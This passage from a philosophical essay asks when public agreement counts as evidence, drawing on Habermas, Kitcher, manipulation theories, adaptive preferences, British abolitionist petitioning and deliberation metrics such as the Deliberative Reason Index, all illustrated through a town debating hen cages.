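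Habermas (1998) argues for this by criticising Kant, who assumed that each person could test a moral rule alone by imagining everyone else's situation. This test works only if people's lives and traditions are fairly similar. A campaigner who puts herself in the farmer's place may imagine a farmer with no debts, so the real farmer has to be there to mention his.

Hens, infants and future generations also have a stake in some norms, but they can't argue. The council could appoint a vet to speak for the hens, but she would have to imagine their situation, which is the method Habermas wanted to replace. People who profit from a practice are a different problem. A cage manufacturer is among those concerned and may never agree to a ban. Habermas can reply that a threat to the manufacturer's profits is a bargaining position, and becomes a moral reason only if others should recognise the loss as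 unfair. This is a good reply, but it requires someone to assess the objections instead of counting them.

The principle is also about what people *could* agree on under good conditions, so no actual vote can prove or refute a norm. A real consultation is evidence only to the extent that it resembles those conditions, and a poll that 350 people answered alone at their computers hardly resembles them.

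Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) describes a similar ideal in more practical terms. The people affected, or their representatives, hold a conversation using the best available information. They are "mutually engaged", meaning each tries to understand what the others want and looks for an outcome that everyone can live with. Kitcher turns this into an 11-step procedure that includes regular reviews of existing practices, even when nobody has complained.

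In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) draws on three historical changes: the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. He sees progress as overcoming present problems, so people can recognise it without knowing the final moral truth. Defenders of slavery failed to meet his conditions, since they usually discussed it without enslaved people, repeated falsehoods about them, and did not look for terms that enslaved people could accept.

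But nobody has held such a conversation on a large scale. The council would have to guess what an ideal conversation about cages would conclude, and a campaigner and an egg producer will guess differently. Mutual engagement could also lead to unjust compromises. If a slaveholder and the people he enslaved looked for terms that everyone could live with, they might settle on shorter hours and fewer whippings. Kitcher could reply that well-informed participants would find those terms intolerable. That reply is surely right about slavery, but it relies on our own judgment of what is tolerable, which the conversation was supposed to supply.

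### Reasons, feelings and manipulation

People's agreement is responsive to reasons if they would have judged differently if the reasons had been different. For example, if injury records had shown that caged hens were healthier than uncaged ones, a responsive resident would have been less opposed to cages. This condition applies the idea behind the symmetry test to one person at a time.

Feelings make this condition hard to apply. A resident who changes her mind after seeing a hen with a broken wing may not have learned any new facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives similar examples, such as graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule that invite people to imagine being on the receiving end. A lot of ordinary moral learning fails the condition if only arguments count as reasons, but if feelings count too, someone has to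 decide which ones fit the facts.

Theories of manipulation try to make this distinction. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Robert Noggle's the most significant attempt. In 1996, Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation, as judged by the influencer's own standards. A campaigner who thinks horror is the right response to cages is not manipulating people by horrifying them, but a consultant who privately thinks cages are harmless would be manipulating them by doing the same.

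Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are unaware of and could not easily discover. Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. He doubts that any precise definition can capture the ordinary concept, but thinks an approximate one would be enough for a legal right against manipulation.

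The consultant's fake letters are manipulative on all three accounts. Open pressure is harder to classify. Suppose neighbours tell a resident that they will stop speaking to her if she supports cages. The threat isn't hidden, and she doesn't have to believe anything false, so neither the hidden-influence account nor Noggle's original one seems to cover it. Noggle has since broadened his account to include any influence that works by inducing a mistake, such as giving in against one's better judgment. Sunstein's definition covers the threat more easily, because the threat gives her nothing to reflect on except the consequences of disobeying.

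A chatbot that argues against cages using only true facts is another disputed case. It influences residents openly and gives them plenty to think about. But if its designer knows that the facts he left out are just as important, he is trying to misdirect residents' attention, and Noggle would count that as manipulation.

Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, sometimes argue that an influence can't be manipulative if some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door. Likewise, a council has to word its question somehow, and every wording has some effect, but that doesn't excuse an official who chooses the wording that suits him.

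These definitions suit people better than software, which may not have intentions. Michael Klenk suggests that manipulation involves influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. An AI mediator that selects drafts for predicted approval comes uncomfortably close to this, although the Habermas Machine lets members respond with critiques.

Consensus can be manufactured without manipulation. The charity that emailed a poll link to its members manipulated nobody, but the 75% result was not evidence about cages. Manipulation can also help someone act on a view she has good reason to hold. The encyclopedia describes a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from returning to an abusive partner she had already decided to leave. Most philosophers would accept that this could be justified overall, even if an honest conversation would have been better.

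### Knowing where a view came from

Suppose the council tells residents exactly how the town's majority came about. Under the disclosure test, their agreement is suspect if they would give up their view once they properly understood how they came to hold it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a version of this test, the "critical theory test", and used it to help distinguish legitimate government from domination. Newey writes in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that citizens' acceptance of a regime "may simply be an artefact of power". *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015) quotes Williams's warning that "people can be drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise".

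John Rawls's publicity condition similarly requires that citizens of a just society be able to know the principles that govern their institutions and the justification for them. A society that depended on its members' delusions would fail this condition even if everyone was content.

The disclosure test lets people judge their own views, so nobody has to first declare the right view. A council can also run the test. In the earlier example, the council revealed that the letters were fake, and 200 residents kept their new view.

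However, passing the test doesn't prove that people have good reasons. Some of the 200 might have forgotten why they changed their minds, or might not want to admit a mistake. A regime that controls schools and newspapers can also shape the standards people use to evaluate what they learn about the regime. If it teaches children that rulers are entitled to shape their subjects' opinions, those children may grow up, learn how their own opinions were shaped, and see nothing wrong with it.

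The test can also count against a well-supported view. A resident who learns that she first opposed cages to impress a boyfriend may drop the view in embarrassment, even though she has since read the injury records. She should review her present reasons before she answers. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) makes a more theoretical objection, that the principle behind the test is in tension with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from practices inherent in politics.

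### Personal history and adaptive preferences

Consider a woman who grew up hearing one side in the version of the town where landlords punished farmers who spoke up for cages. As an adult, she might learn about the punishments, study the farmers' arguments and still oppose cages. Her view passes the disclosure test, but she might also resent how she acquired it. The philosopher John Christman thinks this attitude to the past matters for autonomy. In an influential version of his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She has to judge this without deceiving herself, and free from influences that prevent her from reflecting.

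Christman's account explains why two people with the same opinion can differ in how far it is their own. But everyone acquires some values before they can evaluate how they are acquiring them, including people whose kind parents taught them not to hurt animals. Someone can also approve of a process she ought to have resisted, as when a cult member is grateful for her indoctrination.

Adaptive preferences raise this worry about whole populations. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was interested in people whose desires shrink, without their noticing, to fit the available options. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic might.

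Amartya Sen argued that people who are deprived for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widows reported far less ill health than widowers, although widows were generally more deprived. Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. This is partly why she relies on her list of capabilities and not only on what people say they want.

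Even in a survey with real respondents and a neutral question, many such women might sincerely have said that their treatment was fair. But if deprivation teaches people to accept unfair treatment, their acceptance is hardly evidence that the treatment is fair. Kitcher calls such cases problems of false consciousness, and they are why his procedure does not require anyone to complain first.

Outsiders can abuse this idea. An official who dislikes the result of a poll can always say that poor people have adapted to poverty and don't know what they want. In a related criticism discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire suggests that two economists who called certain sales practices manipulative had inferred this from consumer choices they considered irrational. People may also have good reasons to adapt. Someone who loses her sight and takes up music instead of painting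 hasn't necessarily deceived herself.

Offering people the missing option is a fairer check than overruling them. If women who call their wages fair are offered the same work at equal pay and still call the old wages fair, adaptation is less likely to explain their judgment. If nobody can offer the option, the council could at least ask people who have lived under both arrangements.

### Dissent that gets an answer

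John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that even a true opinion becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it, because people forget the grounds for it. He thought people needed to hear the opposing case from someone who believed it, since a teacher who disagrees with an argument rarely presents it at its best. On this view, the landlords did harm even if cages are wrong, because residents lost the chance to learn why.

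The philosopher of science Helen Longino developed the idea into conditions for a whole community. It needs public places for criticism, shared standards that critics can appeal to, and equal intellectual authority, so that powerful people can't win by rank. Its members also have to change their views when they can't answer a criticism. This last condition is the hardest to fake. The council could appear to meet the others by letting a farmer speak for ten minutes, but a critic could check whether anything he said changed the proposal.

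Dissent is sometimes manufactured too. Tobacco companies, for example, paid people to keep doubting evidence that damaged their business. For convergence to be warranted, it is more reasonable to require a good answer to each serious objection, and to reopen the matter when someone raises a new one, than to require permanent opposition. If opposition had to be permanent, a company could prevent warranted convergence indefinitely by paying dissenters, and a town could not be confident that slavery was wrong unless some residents defended it. Mill suggested that people invent the strongest objections when no real opponent is available.

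### The case against seeking consensus

Some political theorists think these conditions aim at the wrong goal. Chantal Mouffe argues that every consensus reflects existing power and excludes someone. She concludes that a discussion free of both is impossible, and that believing in one makes it harder to see who lost. She wants democracies to let people fight over real alternatives as adversaries who accept one another's right to exist.

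Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders focused on whose views get heard. Young argued that expecting people to make calm, general arguments favours educated speakers, and that greetings, rhetoric and storytelling also help people understand one another. Sanders drew on research about American juries, where men tended to talk more than women and higher-status jurors had more influence. She proposed giving more weight to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to frame it as a contribution to the common good.

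These findings can be read as a stricter version of Habermas's own condition, since a farm worker who attends every meeting but whom nobody takes seriously hasn't been included. They don't show that agreement is worthless. Mouffe's objection is more fundamental, because she thinks no improvement in the meetings would be enough. But even if every agreement excludes someone, it matters whom it excludes and why. Ending slavery overrode the slaveholders' wishes, but that is far easier to justify than letting them control the lives of the people they enslaved. Mouffe's warning is most useful when an official treats a high percentage of agreement as a reason to stop listening.

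Rawls objected to a different demand, that people should agree for the same reasons. He expected people in any free society to hold different religious and philosophical outlooks, and thought that only an oppressive state could make them share one. They could still form an "overlapping consensus", in which each person supports the same principles of justice for moral reasons drawn from her own outlook. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not judge beliefs.

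Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that either side would abandon if it became strong enough to win. A farmer who accepts a ten-year phase-out only because he expects to lose a vote on an immediate ban has agreed to a truce. The council could ask whether he would still support the phase-out if most residents sided with him.

An overlapping consensus can be stable and fair without being strong evidence that its conclusions are correct. Rawls wanted to explain how people who disagree deeply could live under shared institutions, which doesn't require showing that any of their outlooks is true. People with different outlooks can agree by accident, as Miller's religious leaders do. Their different reasons make a conclusion more credible only if each reason bears on it.

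### British abolitionism

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Few people now doubt that this was moral progress. Yet abolitionists used many techniques that would look suspicious in the town, including coordinated petitions, planned meetings and shocking images.

Richard Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* shows how this worked in the port of Plymouth. Local men signed a "requisition" asking the mayor to call a public meeting, which could then approve a petition to Parliament. The signatories whose names survive were mostly of high social standing, and attorneys provided almost a quarter of the names on the largest requisition, in 1826. A year earlier, the chemist John Prideaux had advised a solicitor in a neighbouring town to hold a private meeting first, where the organisers could draft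 the resolutions and settle "the part each individual shall take, in a public meeting".

The wording was flexible too. The 1826 requisition called for the "mitigation" of slavery, but Henry Woollcombe, who chaired the meeting, wrote in his diary that its purpose was also to abolish slavery gradually. Huzzey thinks the organisers emphasised improving conditions because this could attract the broadest support. Someone who signed for milder treatment might therefore have appeared to support emancipation.

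By the summer of 1833, nearly 1.25 million people had signed that year's petitions against colonial slavery, which averaged 263 names each. About 18,000 had petitioned against the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, but their petitions averaged 1,130 names. One commentator, who himself opposed slavery, took the low average as a sign of organised signature-gathering through churches and chapels. Size alone is weak evidence for this, because the Corn Law figures imply only about 16 petitions, which could have come from a few large towns. But petitions for stricter observance of the Sabbath averaged a similar 247 names, which suggests that congregations could produce signatures for quite different causes.

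*The Signatures of Social Structure* (2019), a study of petitioning against the slave trade in Manchester, also found that certain gathering places influenced who signed, beyond the effects of family ties, occupation and active congregations. A person's signature therefore depended partly on where he spent his time, so 1.25 million signatures were much weaker evidence than 1.25 million independent judgments would have been.

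The movement does badly on inclusion. The people with most at stake were thousands of miles away and could not sign a petition at Plymouth's Guildhall. Some still forced their views into the debate. Formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano published accounts of their lives, enslaved people in the colonies brought complaints to magistrates, and a major revolt broke out in Jamaica in late 1831. But the final settlement paid compensation to slaveholders and none to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices". Such a compromise might be expected when the people most affected are left out of the discussion.

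The abolition movement does better on reasons. Plymouth's committee used evidence from parliamentary hearings to draw the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which shows African captives packed together below deck. The image was meant to horrify people, but it showed a real ship, and horror was an appropriate response. On Noggle's account, a sincere abolitionist who displayed it was not manipulating anyone. Slaveholders also had every chance to reply, because they had money, newspapers and seats in Parliament.

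Modern opposition to slavery also easily survives disclosure. In *Remembering 1807*, Oldfield and Wills (2020) discuss the complaint that Britain's bicentenary celebrations in 2007 became a "Wilberfest" that praised the abolitionist William Wilberforce and overshadowed the country's dominant role in the slave trade. Someone who learns about that role, or about Prideaux's private meetings, may think less of British self-congratulation but has no reason to think better of slavery.

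### Method, reasons or outcome

The petitioning itself can't be what makes abolition count as progress. History Workshop's *Petition Petition Petition* calls petitions "a politically neutral technology", which conservatives and reactionaries also used. Huzzey and Miller (2020), in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*, write that petitions encouraged other kinds of political participation rather than substituting for votes. That is a reason to value petitions even if the signature totals were a poor measure of opinion, since a petition could bring someone to a meeting where she heard the evidence for the first time.

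A more natural answer is to judge the consensus by its outcome. Slavery was a terrible wrong, so ending it was progress, however the campaign's organisers collected signatures. But this argument assumes that slavery was wrong, so using the campaign's success to support that belief would be circular.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how people can know that abolition was a case of moral learning without begging the question in this way. She proposes evaluating the process of change. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) says people can discover better norms by reducing bias and by trying out new ways of living. According to a summary of her work on the American abolition movement, Anderson (2015) found that arguments such as the Golden Rule largely failed to overcome biases rooted in racism and inequality. She therefore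 doesn't expect debate alone to overcome such biases.

Emancipation also led to experiments, because every society that ended slavery had to find another way to organise work. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes how freed people in places such as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of that work and helped change what others understood freedom to mean. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. This is a practical reason for inclusion, and it doesn't require unanimous agreement.

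Some biases can be identified without first deciding whether slavery is wrong. This gives Anderson a reply to a critic who calls the appeal to bias circular because a slaveholder might have accused abolitionists of religious bias. For example, a man whose income depends on slavery has a motive to defend it, and someone who refuses to hear enslaved people's testimony is missing evidence about their lives. Neither point shows that slavery is wrong, but together they are reasons to trust the slaveholder's judgment less.

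The history also limits how much later agreement adds as evidence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argues that the British campaign was the first enduring and successful moral movement against slavery, and that its emergence was not inevitable. If the opposition then spread from Britain to other countries, those countries did not reach their views independently. The case against slavery should therefore rest on what it did to the enslaved rather than on how many countries have banned it.

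The outcome of abolition therefore justifies calling it progress, and the evidence people responded to makes it reasonable to say that many of them learned something. The petition total supports neither conclusion, and where people signed because their whole chapel was signing, it exaggerated how many had learned anything.

### Does the origin of a view matter?

All these conditions concern how people came to agree, so a critic may say that using them commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of its merits. But if a consultant faked the letters against cages, it follows only that the letters don't support the case against cages. It would be a fallacy to conclude that cages are acceptable. Similarly, if a faulty X-ray machine prints "fracture" for every hen, a printout is no evidence that a particular hen has a fracture. The hen may well have one, so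 the vet should examine it some other way.

A belief's origin matters most when someone holds it mainly because other people do. If a resident opposed cages only because 85% of the town seemed to, the news about the letters takes away her reason, while a resident who has studied the injury records can ignore it.

A bolder critic may say that only the truth of the conclusion matters. If cages are wrong, a dishonest campaign that ends them two years early spares many hens from suffering, and how the council counted its letters makes no difference to the hens. The argument was far stronger in the case of slavery, because enslaved people had no reason to wait for a better-run petition. Most philosophers accept that a good enough outcome can justify some manipulation, so honest agreement can't always come first.

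But even if this justifies the action, it does not make the resulting agreement evidence of which side is right. The argument also helps only people who already know which side that is. The campaigner and the egg producer are both confident, and if each fakes support for their own view, the council learns only who was better at faking. Future residents will also inherit a consensus that they can't use to check whether anyone made a mistake.

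The table applies the conditions to the ways of producing agreement described in earlier sections. Self-selection leaves three of the conditions intact because each respondent may have a sincere and well-founded view. The problem is who gets counted, and asking respondents about their reasons would not reveal it.

| Mechanism | What it violates | What it can also violate | What it need not affect |
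|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Inclusion, because the people who stay away go uncounted | Informed conversation and answered dissent, if one side stays away | Responsiveness to reasons, disclosure, personal history |
| Wording | Responsiveness to reasons, when equivalent descriptions get different answers | Disclosure, if people would change their answer after seeing both versions; informed conversation and answered dissent, if the options leave out a view | Inclusion, personal history |
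| Vagueness | Informed conversation and answered dissent, because people do not discover that they disagree | Responsiveness to reasons and disclosure, if people would withdraw support on learning how others read the words | Inclusion, personal history |
| Fake support | Informed conversation and responsiveness to reasons, because people rely on a false majority | Inclusion and answered dissent, if pressure silences opponents; disclosure and personal history, if people would reject the view or the way they acquired it | None |
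| Persuasion by language models | None, if the model is accurate, balanced and open about its purpose | Informed conversation, responsiveness to reasons and answered dissent, if it misleads or argues one side; disclosure and personal history, if it hides its purpose | Inclusion |
| AI drafting | Informed conversation, in designs where members never answer one another | Inclusion and answered dissent, if the text drops a minority's objections; responsiveness to reasons and disclosure, if approval depends on how the system selected the draft | Personal history |

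## Measuring the quality of agreement

Suppose two residents agree that "Hens should not be kept in cages". One has read the injury records, can explain why the farmer disagrees, and has held her view for years. The other started to dislike cages last week, has never heard the farmer's case, and assumes the statement still allows large cages. An endorsement rate counts them equally. It leaves out people's reasons, how strongly they hold a view and for how long, whether they understand the other side, and whether they would apply the statement to the same cases.

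Strength is the easiest of these to add, because the council only has to offer "strongly agree" and "slightly agree" as separate answers. The others take more work, and every measure of them can mislead.

### Meta-consensus

In 2006, the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed that a good discussion doesn't have to end in consensus. It can instead produce *meta-consensus*, in which people agree about what deserves consideration but may still disagree about what to do. As Flechtner (2025) explains in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, a master's thesis on measuring deliberation, they distinguish three types:

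- Normative meta-consensus is agreement on which values are legitimate. The campaigner accepts that farmers' livelihoods matter, and the farmer accepts that hens' suffering matters.
- Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement on which beliefs are credible and relevant. Both accept the vet's injury records and the same estimate of what a ban would cost.
- Preference meta-consensus is agreement on which options are open to consideration. Both think the town could reasonably ban cages, phase them out or keep them.

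The council could measure the first type by asking each side whether the other's values are legitimate. Suppose 85% of residents who oppose cages think farmers' livelihoods are a legitimate concern, and 80% of those who accept cages think the same about hens' suffering. The town would then have a lot of meta-consensus even if it split evenly on a ban.

But officials can manufacture meta-consensus too. If the council lists only a phase-out and the status quo, residents may accept both as reasonable options, and nobody will learn how many wanted an immediate ban. People can also agree to take the wrong things seriously. In 1833, a member of Parliament could have thought both emancipation and slaveholders' property claims deserved weight, and the compensation paid to slaveholders reflects that kind of agreement.

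### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, developed a measure based on these ideas. Their Deliberative Reason Index compares how similar people's considerations are with how similar their preferences are. Considerations include values and personal experience as well as beliefs about facts. The method works as follows:

1. Each participant rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, from "most agree" to "most disagree". A citizens' jury on a road through Australia's Daintree rainforest, for example, considered whether erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs.
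2. Each participant ranks a few policy options, such as upgrading the road or closing it.
3. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings.
4. They calculate the distance between the two correlations.
5. They average these distances for each person, then across the group, and convert the result into a score that rises as the average distance falls.
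6. They repeat the survey after the discussion and compare the scores.

The distance comes from plotting each pair as a point on a graph, with considerations on one axis and preferences on the other. On the diagonal line, the two correlations are equal. The shortest distance from a point to that line is

distance = |correlation of considerations − correlation of preferences| / √2

If two residents rank five options identically except for swapping two neighbouring ones, their rankings have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation is 0.7 if the rankings differ only because one resident moved a single option two places.

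| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet and campaigner | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Vet and food inspector | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Campaigner and farmer | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.07 |

The vet and the campaigner see the issue in similar ways and want similar policies. The vet and the inspector want almost the same policies, but their stated considerations don't explain why. The campaigner and the farmer disagree about nearly everything, yet they are as consistent as the vet and the campaigner, because their different views of the issue match their different preferences. A group can therefore score well on consistency even if its members agree on very little.

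### Results from deliberative forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, and scores rose in 16 of them. The average gain was about 0.11, on a scale where random answers score about 0 and most groups score between 0 and 1. The Daintree jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Its 12 members had agreed on many considerations beforehand, but misleading claims from both environmental and development interests had divided them over what to do.

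The gains were largest where participants had worked out their own discussion rules at the start. In a Swedish study, a group that did this and also received mindfulness training rose from 0.43 to 0.67, while a group that received only a briefing on good discussion rose from 0.34 to 0.53.

In the same study, the score of a control group that had no discussion fell from 0.40 to 0.28. This supports the claim that discussion caused the gains, but it also shows that the score of a group of 20 can move by 0.12 without any discussion, which is about as much as the average gain. The survey data covered only 387 of the 722 forum participants. At one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics left when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the score then improved. Dropout can therefore raise this index, as it can raise an endorsement rate.

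In *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, Veri and Niemeyer (2025) added three Swiss forums and found an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations. Scores improved most when group-building came before a long discussion with little or no voting. Voting, participants with a direct stake in the issue, and a strong influence on policy were associated with weaker gains, no change or declines. If these features caused the difference, a council that promises a binding vote may get worse reasoning. But the forums also differed in topic and membership, and 22 are too few to separate the causes with confidence.

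Scores are strictly comparable only between groups that answered the same survey. They also depend on the formula used. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), the manual for a software package that calculates the index, gives both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula. The package can also test whether the link between considerations and preferences is likely to be due to chance. A council that used the index should publish which formula it used and the test result with the score.

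### What the index can miss

Conformity can improve the score when people initially agree more on considerations than on preferences. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that it should lower the score, because people who give in to a group adopt its preferences without adopting its considerations. But suppose two residents' considerations correlate at 0.8 and their preferences at only 0.3. If one of them simply copies the other's ranking, the correlation of their preferences rises to 1 and the distance falls from 0.35 to 0.14, which improves their score. In many of the forums, participants did start out agreeing more on considerations than on preferences.

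The researchers also reply that participants answered the surveys privately, so they had nothing to gain socially from conforming, and that pairs who still disagreed after the discussion also became more consistent, which copying would not explain. These are good reasons to think that conformity did not cause all of the gains. But a one-sided chatbot could genuinely change both what residents believe about hens and which policy they prefer, and the index would count the result as better reasoning.

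A more basic objection is that people may rightly agree for different reasons. The vet wants to ban cages because hens suffer in them, and the inspector because she thinks they spread salmonella. Both reasons may be good, and two separate reasons may support a ban better than one. Yet the index gives the pair a lower score because their reasons differ. It would do the same to many members of what Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

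A defender could reply that participants rate whether they agree with a statement, not whether it motivates them. After a good discussion, the vet could accept that cages spread salmonella and the inspector could accept that hens suffer, so their ratings would converge even if each still cared most about her own reason. This reply works for facts that both can check, but less well for the priest who thinks God entrusted animals to human care, because an atheist vet may never agree with him.

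A group that is consistently wrong can also score highly on the index. If every resident thought that hens' suffering did not matter and ranked keeping cages first, their considerations and preferences would match perfectly. Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately avoid judging the content of a group's conclusions. People who disagree about ethics can therefore use the index, but a high score does not show that a view is right.

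Finally, the score depends on which statements the survey includes. Suppose a farmer and a shopkeeper agree on every statement about hens and egg prices, but the farmer opposes a cage ban because he still owes money on his cages. If no statement mentions debt, he will look inconsistent even though he has a financial reason that the survey left out.

Writing a complete set of statements usually requires interviews and a lot of reading. Flechtner tried to automate this for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs. His software compared paragraphs from news articles with example statements on each part of the topic, then gave the closest matches to a language model, which drafted the survey. To test the method, he used it to recreate an existing survey on Swiss food policy. He judged that it reproduced 20 of the 41 statements and 7 of the 8 policy options.

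The software missed some pessimistic statements and a fringe claim that global warming would benefit food production. Some of the other gaps were only differences in style. But the answers of people with unusual views are the hardest to explain without the right statements. The town council could ask residents what the draft survey had left out before calculating anyone's consistency.

### How people argue

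The Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003, scores the discussion itself. It covers participation, how fully people justify their positions, what kinds of reasons they give, how respectful they are, and whether they offer constructive proposals. A farmer who says "a ban would bankrupt me because I still owe money on my cages" would score higher for justification than one who says "a ban would be a disaster".

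Niemeyer and colleagues object that the index rewards good procedure without checking whether people weighed all the relevant considerations. People at a meeting could be polite and give many reasons while ignoring the vet's report. Researchers also have not established thresholds for high and low quality, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*.

The index may also favour educated speakers. At Europolis, a deliberative poll with participants from across Europe, researchers found that the least educated participants were the least skilled at deliberating, especially those from the edges of the continent. But the people who gave the most sophisticated justifications also listened respectfully to those with weaker communication skills. A farm worker might therefore score low but still influence the group by describing what he sees in the henhouse.

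### Later interviews and counter-arguments

Asking people again after several months can show whether their agreement lasts. The council should interview the same people each time, because a stable total can hide a lot of change. If support is 75% in both January and July, nobody may have changed their mind, or a quarter of residents may have stopped supporting the statement while another quarter started.

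The persuasion experiments show why it is useful to interview people a second time. A month after people had discussed a policy with an AI, less than half of the effect on their opinions remained, whereas the effect of accurate conversations about conspiracy theories had not changed significantly after two months. But a view can last without being justified. Children who grew up hearing only the landlords' side, for example, could oppose cages for life. People can also abandon a good view because they have forgotten the evidence for it. In addition, those who skip the second interview may differ from those who answer.

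A counter-argument test is quicker. The council asks for people's views, shows them the best case against those views, and asks again. It should test both supporters and opponents. Suppose support starts at 75%, then 10% of supporters and 30% of opponents change their minds. The same number of people switch each way (7.5% of all residents), so support is still 75%, even though opponents were three times as likely to switch.

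Surviving this test is evidence for a view only if a sound view is more likely to survive than an unsound one. If a majority against cages would withstand the farmer's best argument 80% of the time when its case was sound and 40% of the time when it was not, a visitor who was 50% confident in the case beforehand should be about 67% confident after seeing the majority survive. A very skilled persuader, such as the AI in those experiments, could remove the difference between those two rates. The council should therefore give the farmer and the campaigner the same space and similar help, and let them choose their own arguments.

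### Asking which value is wiser

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a different approach called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot asks people what they think matters in a particular situation, rather than which policy they support, and helps them describe the value behind their answer. Participants then read about someone who moves from one value to another and judge whether that person has become wiser. The software combines these judgments into a "moral graph", with arrows pointing towards the values that people consider wiser.

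In the town, a resident might move from "eggs should be as cheap as possible" to "eggs should be affordable without causing avoidable suffering". If most people who read the story think this is a gain in wisdom, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The farmer and the campaigner might agree on that arrow but disagree about whether the suffering is avoidable.

When the researchers tried the method on divisive questions, including advice about abortion, values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, although nobody had chosen experts in advance. This is encouraging, because an endorsement rate gives such people no extra influence. But an arrow still depends on a vote, and the result depends on how someone tells the story. A chatbot could make one value sound wiser by describing it more warmly, or merge two values that the people who hold them consider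 different. The council could check for this by also testing a story in which someone moves between the values in the opposite direction.

### Understanding opponents and scoring statements

The council can test people's claims to understand the other side by asking them to explain its case. A campaigner would write the best argument for keeping cages, and farmers would judge whether they recognised it as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan has called a version of this the "ideological Turing test", in which someone tries to pass as an opponent. A lobbyist might pass without giving the argument any weight, so the test measures knowledge of a view rather than openness to it.

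Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, studied whether hearing opponents' reasons improves the statements people write. They asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers. The students tried to win as much support as possible from 90 Americans who had already been interviewed, and a language model predicted each interviewee's support. One group of students could hear interviewees explain their views, while the other saw only how support was distributed.

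Students who heard the explanations rated their understanding of others at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 in the other group. These ratings were self-reported, but the students' writing also changed. On a rubric for whether each statement acknowledged competing concerns, their statements averaged 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.31 in the other group.

The full rubric scores a statement without considering its popularity:

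quality = *V* × (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*) / 3

*V* is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense. *S* measures how specific the statement is, from 0 to 3. *J* measures how clearly it gives a reason, from 0 to 2, and *P* is 1 if it acknowledges another perspective.

"Hens should be treated humanely" would probably score 0, because it gives no policy, reason or competing concern. "The town should phase out cages over ten years" might get 2 points for specificity and none for anything else, scoring 0.22. "The town should phase out cages over ten years, with grants for farmers funded by a tax on eggs, because caged hens often break bones" could score 1.

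Both groups of students ended with about 70 to 75% predicted support. Their average quality scores were 0.46 and 0.35, but the study was so small that chance could explain the difference. One student who could not hear the explanations described adding words to "mask the meaning" of a statement. Ravi and colleagues conclude that popularity and quality are not equivalent, and warn that broad support can rest on incompatible reasons.

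The rubric checks whether a statement gives a reason, not whether the reason is good. A statement that cages should be banned because they attract ghosts would get full marks for justification. A language model did most of the scoring, so a drafter could use a similar model to find wording that scored well.

### A reporting sheet for the town

The council could publish several of these measures beside the endorsement rate. Suppose it is considering the statement "The town should phase out cages over ten years". The table compares two hypothetical votes, each with 75% endorsement from a random sample of 1,000 residents.

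| What the council reports | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Support among those who answered | 75% (600 of 800) | 75% (150 of 200) |
| Possible support in the full sample, whatever the missing people think | 60% to 80% | 15% to 95% |
| Supporters who agree strongly | 60% | 20% |
| Most common reason supporters give | Hens' injuries | "Most people seem to agree" |
| Supporters who think the statement rules out installing new cages next year | 90% | 50% |
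| Supporters who accept farmers' livelihoods as a legitimate concern | 80% | 35% |
| Supporters who still agree after reading the farmer's best argument | 90% | 60% |
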